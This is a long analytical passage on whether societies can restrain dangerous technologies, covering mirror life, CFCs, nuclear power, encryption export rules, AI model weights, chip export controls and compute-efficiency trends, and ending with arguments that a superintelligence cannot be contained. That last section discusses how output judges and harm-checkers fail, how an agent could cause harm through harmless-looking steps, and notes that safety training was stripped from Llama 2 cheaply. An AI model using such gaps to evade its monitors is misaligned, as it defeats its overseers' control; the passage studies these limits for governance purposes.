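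Nobody had built a mirror cell by July 2026. That month, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reported that some laboratories had said they aimed to build one and that experts thought it could be possible within a few decades. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment had recommended starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for regulation. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects others of trying, and to work openly with China. They think secrecy would be impractical and would encourage the competition it was meant to avoid.

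The Asilomar method of starting cautiously and learning from experiments would not work for a living mirror-image cell, because after the first successful experiment it might already be too late, as Good feared with an intelligence explosion. So far there is little temptation to make one. Chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules, including possible drugs, without a living mirror cell, and a weapon that spread through the world's ecosystems would also threaten its owner. The danger is that somebody will make one anyway because they disbelieve the warning or expect to keep the organism contained.

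### Replacing CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were already a large business when scientists discovered the harm they did. Manufacturers used these cheap, nonflammable, nontoxic gases in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

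The treaty at first only committed its members to halving their use of CFCs by the end of the century. But it let them tighten the limits after regular scientific reviews, without ratifying a new treaty each time. By 1992, the richer countries had agreed to stop production almost entirely by 1996.

Substitutes made the cuts affordable. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, publicly supported international limits in 1986. It believed it could develop replacements, but these would cost more, so customers would not switch while they could still buy CFCs. A worldwide limit therefore created a market for DuPont's new products. Some of those products turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 members agreed to cut them too.

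Trade penalties discouraged countries from staying out of the treaty. Members could not buy CFCs from nonmembers, and the treaty later restricted sales of CFCs to nonmembers and imports from them of goods containing the chemicals. A country outside the treaty would therefore lose more of its market as others joined, whereas in an arms race, restraint by others increases the reward for going ahead. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 richer members promised to pay for a fund to cover the additional cost of switching. China and India had refused to join without such help, and both joined within two years of the promise. The fund has since committed more than $4 billion, and every country in the United Nations has ratified the treaty.

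The treaty required members to end nearly all production of CFCs by 2010. It relies mainly on governments' own reports, which showed no violations. But in May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues announced that the amount of CFC-11 in the air, a gas once used to make foam, had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 metric tons, or a quarter, and that the source was probably in eastern Asia. Campaigners soon found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas because it was cheaper. In 2019 scientists combined measurements from South Korea and Japan with wind records, much as Meselson's team had done at Sverdlovsk, and traced around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 worldwide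 emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

Scientists caught these cheats without entering a factory, because CFC-11 has no natural source, stays in the air for decades and spreads around the world. It still took them about six years. A secret activity that released nothing into the air could have gone on longer.

### Lists of tempting technologies

Since about 2022, researchers who worry about AI have collected examples like these to test whether restraint is as rare as Vinge thought. Grace lists medical research, nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food and human cloning among the valuable technologies that concern about safety or ethics seems to have slowed. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. She also points out that progress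 can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into penicillin until 1939. She guesses that economic forces are weaker than people think, and that societies make real choices about technology.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test, under which somebody must have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists many plausible cases, including CFCs and the genetic engineering of humans, but AI Impacts had investigated only three: nuclear power, geoengineering and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

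Geoengineers could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring benefits about a thousand times as large, yet scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. The norm against such research depended heavily on a few respected people. In 2006 the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen published a paper on the idea, and within two years the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold. A startup called Stardust raised $60 million in 2025 to develop the technology.

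Volunteer infection trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives, but no one ran one for COVID until after several vaccines had been approved. Korzekwa attributes this partly to the incentives of regulators and ethics boards, who are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful.

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, assembled the largest collection, with about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. He cautioned that many needed much more investigation. *Paths Untaken* (2022), his essay for the legal website Verfassungsblog, mentions nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that would scatter radioactive dust, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and a bomb proposed by Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. English investors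 neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

### Nuclear power in the United States

Nuclear power is the best documented of the three cases that AI Impacts investigated. It provides about 70 percent of France's electricity but only about 20 percent of America's, although the United States had a head start. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Safety regulators kept tightening the rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. No reactor begun in the United States between 1978 and 2013 was finished. The two reactors built since then, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion and opened seven years late, as their former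 project director wrote in the Washington Examiner.

The slowdown reinforced itself. Manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them, but Korzekwa notes that American companies built too few reactors to learn much, so the reactors stayed expensive.

To estimate what the country gave up, AI Impacts supposes that nuclear plants had replaced a fifth of its electricity supply, or roughly 800 terawatt-hours a year. Coal plants cause about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, so replacing coal would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. Replacing natural gas, which causes about three deaths per terawatt-hour, would prevent about 2,400. Nuclear plants producing the same electricity would cause about 24 deaths a year.

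Analysts disagree about how much of this was due to regulation. Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* blames the rules rather than the industry's habit of building every plant to a different design. The New Atlantis' *A Nuclear Renaissance?* gives equal weight to unfavorable economics and argues that advocates exaggerate the role of public fear. AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, argues that government policies and the technology's own complexity kept nuclear power from becoming competitive. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities canceled dozens of planned reactors. More recently, nuclear power has faced strong competition from cheap gas. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that American gas plants have more than tripled their output since 2000 while nuclear output has stayed flat, but attributes much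 of the difference to uneven regulation.

Construction costs rose much less steeply in France than in America, and South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. The physics is the same everywhere, so national choices about regulation and industry must explain a good part of the difference. Politics was clearly decisive in Italy, where voters rejected nuclear power after Chernobyl, and in Germany, which decided to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

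The American restraint is now weakening, partly because of AI. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) describes technology firms as major backers of new nuclear plants to power their data centers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an overhaul of the nuclear regulator, including faster licensing decisions. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that loosening the rules for AI could expose the public to more radiation.

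### Which cases hold up

Maas thinks his list may be too short, because textbooks describe the bombs that countries built, while an abandoned design may be recorded only in an archive, or not at all. But a list of abandoned technologies cannot show how common restraint is unless someone also counts the tempting technologies that people built. Maas and Grace were looking for examples of restraint, and a search for cases where restraint failed would also have produced a long list.

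Many of the examples also have more ordinary explanations. Nuclear-powered aircraft needed heavy shielding to protect the crew, and long-range missiles made them unnecessary. Maas suggests that electric cars failed in the early twentieth century because buyers thought gasoline cars more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time are a likelier reason. Teller's giant bomb had little military use because ordinary hydrogen bombs could already destroy any city. Maas also cites a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, but historians have since found that villagers there kept many guns to protect their crops.

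Korzekwa's own main doubt is about who would have profited, because large benefits to society are a weak temptation to decision-makers who cannot collect them. A country that cooled the planet would pay the full cost and share the benefit with everyone else. Most of the gain from cleaner electricity goes to the people who breathe the air, and a drug company could not have charged for all the lives an earlier vaccine would have saved.

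The abandoned nuclear weapons programs hold up best against these objections. *Paths Untaken* counts between 31 and 38 programs that governments undertook or considered, most of which ended without a bomb. These governments gave up a real military advantage, although some had an ally's protection and none would have been the first to get the bomb. The CFC ban also holds up, since it closed a profitable industry and survived serious cheating, but it might have failed without substitutes. Nuclear power shows that regulation can slow a useful technology for decades in a rich country, but not that it can do so everywhere. The taboo on edited babies has held so far, but for most of that time editing was too risky to be worth much. Recombinant DNA is only an example of a short pause, geoengineering is a doubtful example because its benefits are so widely shared, and mirror life is too recent to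 count.

No leading power in these cases held back because it had decided to let a rival take a decisive lead. Grace answers that if an AI would probably destroy whoever built it, building it offers no advantage, and a government that understood this would have no reason to race for it. Her answer depends on governments agreeing about the danger before anyone builds the AI. Maas is less hopeful, because the technologies that people abandoned often took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, whereas AI companies can sell each improvement. Korzekwa adds that doubling the number of nuclear plants roughly doubles the risk, but a single AI system might endanger the whole world. In that case, regulation as effective as that of American nuclear power would still not be enough.

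## Encryption software, AI model weights and AI chips

Joy worried most about technologies that people could copy without any rare material. Software is the clearest example, and in the 1990s the United States tried to stop strong encryption software from leaving the country. Model weights are just as easy to copy, but AI training chips are not.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. For much of the twentieth century, armies and intelligence agencies were almost the only users of strong encryption. In 1976 the researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for people to exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key. The following year three mathematicians at MIT turned the idea into a working system.

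American law classed encryption products as munitions, and in the early 1990s the government usually refused to license exports of software with keys longer than 40 bits (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015, *Doomed to Repeat History?*). A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the number. Americans could use any encryption at home, but Froomkin (1996, *It Came From Planet Clipper*) thought the export rules probably slowed its spread there too. Many companies could not afford to make two versions of a product, so they sold the weak one everywhere.

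In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email and files. PGP's distributors uploaded it only to American sites, but foreign users soon had copies. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years for possibly exporting it illegally, and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. Zimmermann (2023) recalled that Britain and France had also restricted exports of strong encryption. Even several governments acting together could not remove a program that was already on thousands of computers.

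### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed to give the public strong encryption that the government could still decrypt. Engineers had designed a microchip for telephones, the Clipper chip, and two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. With legal authorization, the agencies would combine the halves so that the police could listen in. Companies did not have to use the chip, but the government planned to buy so many Clipper phones that the rest of the market would adopt it.

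Only two of the 320 public comments on the plan were favorable. Diffie objected that Clipper again made people trust a third party with their keys, when the main benefit of his method was that they no longer had to. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government held the keys when others, such as PGP, were available. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that users could keep Clipper's encryption while disabling the part that gave the government access.

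Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the final blow. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* instead credits the industry's argument that giving the government access to keys would hold back American technology companies abroad. The second explanation fits later events better, because the government spent three more years promoting software versions of the scheme, and these failed too, even though they did not use the chip Blaze had found to be flawed. Foreign customers had little reason to buy products that the US government could unlock, and the European Commission rejected the idea in 1997.

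### Source code as a book

In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with encryption programs printed in the back, and a floppy disk containing the same programs. The department ruled that he could export the book anywhere but that the disk was a munition. Karn sued on free-speech grounds, and a judge dismissed the case in 1996.

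PGP's developers used this distinction to export a new version legally. They printed its source code in books totaling thousands of pages and shipped them abroad. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and rebuilt the program, so the law had made copying more tedious but had not prevented it.

The government relaxed the rules in stages from 1996. In January 2000 it allowed exports of encryption of any strength to nearly all private users and let programmers publish source code freely, though exports to sanctioned countries remained banned. By then the restrictions served little purpose, because comparable products were available abroad. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries, and found that these products were on average about as good as American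 ones. An industry study estimated that the restrictions would likely cost the American economy $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, and 258 members of the House of Representatives, a majority, sponsored a bill to loosen them.

The controls delayed strong encryption, since for most of the 1990s many people abroad used weakened American products. But computers kept getting faster while the legal key length stayed the same. In 1997 a graduate student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using a network of about 250 computers. Weakened encryption also remained in products after the law changed. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and phones into using "export-grade" keys, which by then took only hours to crack.

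Kehl and colleagues work for a group that campaigns for strong encryption, but it is hard to dispute their main point that online banking and shopping came to depend on the technology the government had tried to restrict. The government lost control, and most people benefited. Encryption mainly protects its users, but a general AI could do far more harm in the wrong hands, so losing control of it might turn out much worse.

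### Model weights

In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced a family of language models called LLaMA. It sent the weights only to researchers it had approved. About a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but users had already downloaded them, and within days programmers were running the smallest model on laptops. That July Meta made the next version, Llama 2, available to almost anyone.

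Paul Scharre, a defense analyst in Washington, described the problem that month in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*: "All it takes is one person to leak the model". But he thought control had become more feasible, because the leading companies had stopped publishing their models' weights. People could use those models only through websites and apps, where the companies could watch for misuse.

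Other companies, many of them Chinese, have since published the weights of very capable models. The developers of these open-weight models cannot monitor or withdraw a copy once someone has downloaded it. Safety training does not solve this, because it can be removed. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed it from Llama 2 models, including the largest, for less than $200 each.

In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In late 2026 the leading open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind. The gap is wider if we count the stronger models that companies have built but not released. Even so, if a closed model gains a dangerous ability, people may have less than a year to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

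The United States briefly tried to control weights directly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a license to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted open-weight models, much as the State Department had let Karn export his book. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed the control on weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

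On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own controls, which would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. So neither government has tried to recall published weights, and it is hard to see how either could.

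### Why chips are easier to control

The policy researcher Ben Buchanan describes AI as the product of data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are information, so governments have concentrated on chips, which provide the computing power. Lennart Heim, who studies computing power, told CyberScoop that controlling hardware was the best form of governance "we have available", though not the best imaginable.

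Few companies can make the necessary chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The United States can therefore restrict the supply with the help of a few allies, somewhat as the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts sensitive nuclear exports.

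Large data centers are also hard to hide. Training a model with 10^26 operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, if each ran at 40 percent of its top speed. With cooling, they would draw around 40 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and developers usually need permits and a grid connection. Inspectors could use this evidence to judge how big a data center is, but not what its owner is computing. They would still have to distinguish forbidden training from ordinary business use, the same kind of difficulty that the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants saw in reactors.

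Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, accept that chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium but do not think the two are similar enough for the comparison to hold. They argue that the industry's concentration is temporary, because every restriction gives China a stronger reason to build its own chips. In their view, export controls give governments a limited time, which they have to decide how to use. They also point out that a country needs fewer restricted chips if a slightly older or open-weight model is good enough for most business and military purposes.

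Horowitz and Kahn's argument is strong against permanent prevention but weaker against delay. It would also matter less if a superintelligence gave its first owner a lasting advantage, since a rival's slightly older model would then be no substitute. They concede that such a breakthrough is possible but consider it unproven.

### American export controls, 2022–2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, has changed the chip rules repeatedly since 2022:

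| Date | American measure | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Barred sales to China of the fastest AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips | Nvidia designed chips for China, including the H800, that fell just within the limits |
| October 2023 | Widened the limits to cover those chips | Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20 |
| January 2025 | Set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips | The Trump administration declined to enforce it |
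| April 2025 | Required a license to sell the H20 to China | The administration reversed course in July |
| December 2025 | Agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 percent of sales | Nvidia's newest chips stayed off limits |
| November 2026 | Required licenses to supply data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Took effect on November 19 |

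Some of these reversals came from bargaining with China. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, closing an easy way around the blacklist. It suspended the rule that November during a trade truce, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027.

Smugglers have got around the controls too. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, the research group where Scharre works, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Chips are harder to trace than uranium because they emit no radiation and companies ship them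 in large numbers for legitimate uses.

The biggest known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centers in Southeast Asia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Singapore has investigated whether exporters falsely declared servers' destinations, and Malaysia is looking into whether anyone sent chips on from there. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

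Chinese companies that could rent chips abroad did not need to smuggle them. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the November 2026 rule as an attempt to close this gap in the rules.

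The new rule requires a license to supply chips to any data center in the world if the supplier knows the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers that already provide such computing power have 90 days to get a license. Sellers also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion, unless the customer is American.

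Enforcement has depended heavily on politics. The Associated Press reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

### What the controls did to China

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that performed about as well as some leading American ones. DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 H800s, chips Nvidia had designed to fit within the 2022 limits. The H800s were legal when DeepSeek bought them, so V3 is better evidence that the first limits were too loose than that controls cannot work. Critics took V3 as proof that the controls had failed, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier that year that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

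China's own chipmakers, led by Huawei, have improved, but they cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, which makes it harder to produce fast chips in large numbers. The controls have probably limited Chinese companies' computing power, and therefore how many users they can serve and experiments they can run. But the controls have not stopped those companies from staying within months of the best American models. Nobody knows how much further behind they would be without smuggled, rented and once-legal chips, or how much closer they would be without the controls.

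### How efficiency weakens a limit on computing power

The computing power needed to train an AI model to a given level of ability falls every year as researchers find better training methods, while the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes slowly.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, and assumed that

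capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is how much a model gains from more compute and *b* is the quality of its training methods. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, which gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

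Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to train today. After *t* years at this rate it would take 10^26 ÷ 6^*t*. After two years that is about 2.8 × 10^24, and after about 2.6 years it drops below 10^24. The number of chips falls in proportion:

| When | Operations needed | H100 chips for a 100-day run | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 10^26 | About 29,000 | About 40 megawatts |
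| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 810 | About 1.1 megawatts |
| In 2.6 years | 10^24 | About 290 | About 0.4 megawatts |

The first of these data centers would be easy to spot by satellite, but the last would fit in an ordinary office building. The November 2026 rule has the same weakness. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies when a data center, or a group of linked ones, gives companies from the restricted countries more than 12 million units of processing performance, which is roughly 760 H100s. That many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but only about three and a half months to perform 2.8 × 10^24. To keep covering AI systems of the same ability, the government would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would subject more ordinary businesses to the rule.

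This calculation depends on the sixfold rate, which is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates from the three families of Meta models ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold a year, and at that rate reaching 10^24 would take 4.2 years. DeepSeek's V3 provides a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that the 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. V3 beat it on most tests 21 months later with about 3.3 × 10^24, roughly a sixth as many. That is slower than sixfold a year, though V3 was also the better model.

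Several things could slow the decline. Many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, where one technique saves 10 percent at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate at every scale because they lacked the data to test this. If Davidson's pattern is common, someone trying to get below 10^24 would benefit less than the leading companies do. Those companies also keep many of their methods secret, and discovering new ones takes a lot of computing power for experiments, so a small group could not easily repeat the work.

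Other developments would speed up the decline. Each year, chips deliver about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar as the year before, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which also warns that AI may soon automate much of the search for better algorithms. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which costs less than starting from scratch. Developers have also begun to spread training over many slower chips in different places, which would leave no single large building to detect by satellite.

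Leading companies are already training models with less computation than some regulatory thresholds. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were among the most capable in the world at release. If the American control on model weights had survived, it would not have covered most of that year's Claude models.

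The disclosure alarmed some people who favor international limits on computing power. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous thread on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring chips. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" probably leaves out Anthropic's strongest models, and guessed that matching one of them would still take about 10^26 operations even with the latest methods. If Nesov is right, the limit still covers the models that matter most, but it won't for long if efficiency keeps improving at close to the estimated rate.

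Anthropic now wants regulators to lower the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that cofounder Sam McCandlish said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. At a sixfold yearly rate of progress, the tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months. McCandlish also wants rules to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

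In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not reflect the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. Outsiders would also find it much harder to check than a building full of chips, because they would need access to the model or have to trust the company's figure.

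## Mathematical arguments that a superintelligence cannot be controlled

Limits on chips and model weights affect who can build a general AI. Several computer scientists argue that controlling a superintelligence is mathematically impossible, whoever built it. If they are right, scientific control will fail, and governments can only try to stop anyone from building one. The best-known of these arguments rests on a theorem the British mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936.

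### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish, and others run forever. It is easy to tell that a program that counts to ten and stops will finish and that one that keeps adding one to a number will not, but other programs are harder to judge. Suppose a program checks the even numbers from four upward and stops only if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Determining whether it will stop would settle a question that mathematicians first asked in 1742.

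The halting problem is to find one method that correctly determines, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop. Turing proved that no such method exists. Suppose there were one, called H. We could then write a program that applies H to its own code, runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever, so H would be wrong either way. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare H to a library catalog that lists whether each book will ever have a sequel. The catalog cannot be right about an author who looks up the entry for her own book and does the reverse.

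Turing's theorem does not make every program unpredictable. It only rules out a method that works on all of them.

### Why no harm-checker is perfect

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this theorem to AI. Suppose engineers have a perfect harm-checker. They can give it any program and any input, and it always reports, in a finite time, whether running the program would harm people. The proof that it cannot exist has four steps:

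1. Choose any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I without affecting the outside world. If T finishes, HaltHarm then does something harmful.
3. Give HaltHarm to the harm-checker. HaltHarm is harmful if T stops and harmless if T runs forever, so the checker's answer also reveals whether T stops.
4. This works for every T and I, so the harm-checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

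Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program at all, on input as complicated as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can contain it, meaning stop it whenever it would do harm and let it act otherwise. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that if the algorithm gave no answer, nobody would know whether it was still analyzing the threat or had already stopped the AI.

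In their first version, from 2016, they claimed that containment was impossible in principle. By 2021 they had narrowed this to "total containment" and conceded that an approximate checker might have an arbitrarily low error rate, though never zero.

### Checking one program instead of all of them

The most direct reply is *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. It points out that engineers need to check only the program they want to run, not every possible program. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

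The argument doesn't depend on intelligence, either. HaltHarm is a trivial program, and the same theorem rules out a perfect checker for phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without proof that none will start a nuclear war, but they doubt that we could be equally relaxed about a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it comes from what such a machine could do rather than from the theorem.

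One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples shows how much can be proved case by case. A "busy beaver" is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general method can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper was written, about 40 programs of size five seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online group of amateurs and researchers settled whether each program of that size stops, with a computer-checked proof. But the work needed grows without limit as programs get larger, and an AI model is vastly larger than these programs.

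A checker can also refuse any program that it cannot prove safe. If it refuses whenever a time limit runs out, Rahwan's difficulty disappears. Such a checker might never approve a harmful program. The theorem allows this, because it only rules out a checker that also approves every harmless one. But the checker will refuse some useful systems. One that refused everything would be safe but useless, and the theorem does not establish how close to that extreme a practical checker would have to be.

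Engineers can reduce refusals by writing programs that are easy to check. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that this works only for restricted kinds of software, such as train scheduling, and that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not be restricted in this way. CSER answered that designers could build even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. This answer has become weaker since 2021, because AI agents now constantly write and run new programs. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that they can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to produce in months. Designers would have to check those programs too, or stop the agents from running them.

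### Building from proven parts

Melo and colleagues accept the theorem and conclude that safety has to be part of an AI's design. They propose starting with a few operations that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Infinitely many AIs could be built this way, and all of them would have the property.

They put special weight on making sure the AI always stops. If it does, and its input has a fixed length, engineers could in principle test every possible input, but in practice there are far too many. A 300-bit input, about 37 characters of text, can take 2^300 forms. That is roughly 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

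Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A second program, the judge, examines each output before it leaves the system and replaces any it rejects with a stock answer known to be acceptable. The judge has to assess only individual outputs, not everything the AI might ever do. The filter uses extra computing power and makes the AI less accurate when it substitutes the stock answer.

The guarantee can fail when the AI works as an agent, repeatedly acting on its own earlier output, because the process may never stop even if each step does. Shutting the agent down after a fixed number of steps solves that problem, but the agent could still do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless, unless the judge also considers the whole series.

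The largest gap in Melo and colleagues' argument is the assumption that someone has already written a program that correctly decides whether an output fits human values. They call writing such a program the main difficulty in practice.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), replying to Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, grants that one can, in principle, check a single finite machine at a single moment. But a general AI that improves itself will turn into other machines, and a certificate for the first does not cover its successors. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem shows that no general method can confirm every rule that holds in all finite structures, even though one can check whether a rule holds in any particular structure.

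He also proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it rewrites its own code by some computable procedure. He argues that a second AI couldn't solve this problem, because an AI able to audit a general AI would itself be general and would need its own auditor. In his view, a system can be certified as permanently safe only if it has stopped changing what it does, and he counts such systems as narrow AI.

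The proof is about an algorithm that must judge every possible rewrite, so the reply to Alfonseca and colleagues also applies here. A system could accept only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita calls this kind of method a sacrifice, because the system gives up some improvements it could have made, but he does not call it impossible.

His argument also depends heavily on his definition of general AI, which requires open-ended self-modification. An AI with fixed weights might do most intellectual work as well as a skilled human and still not meet this definition. Its developers could check it before release, then check its replacement separately. Checking would slow them somewhat, and a competitor who skipped it might overtake them.

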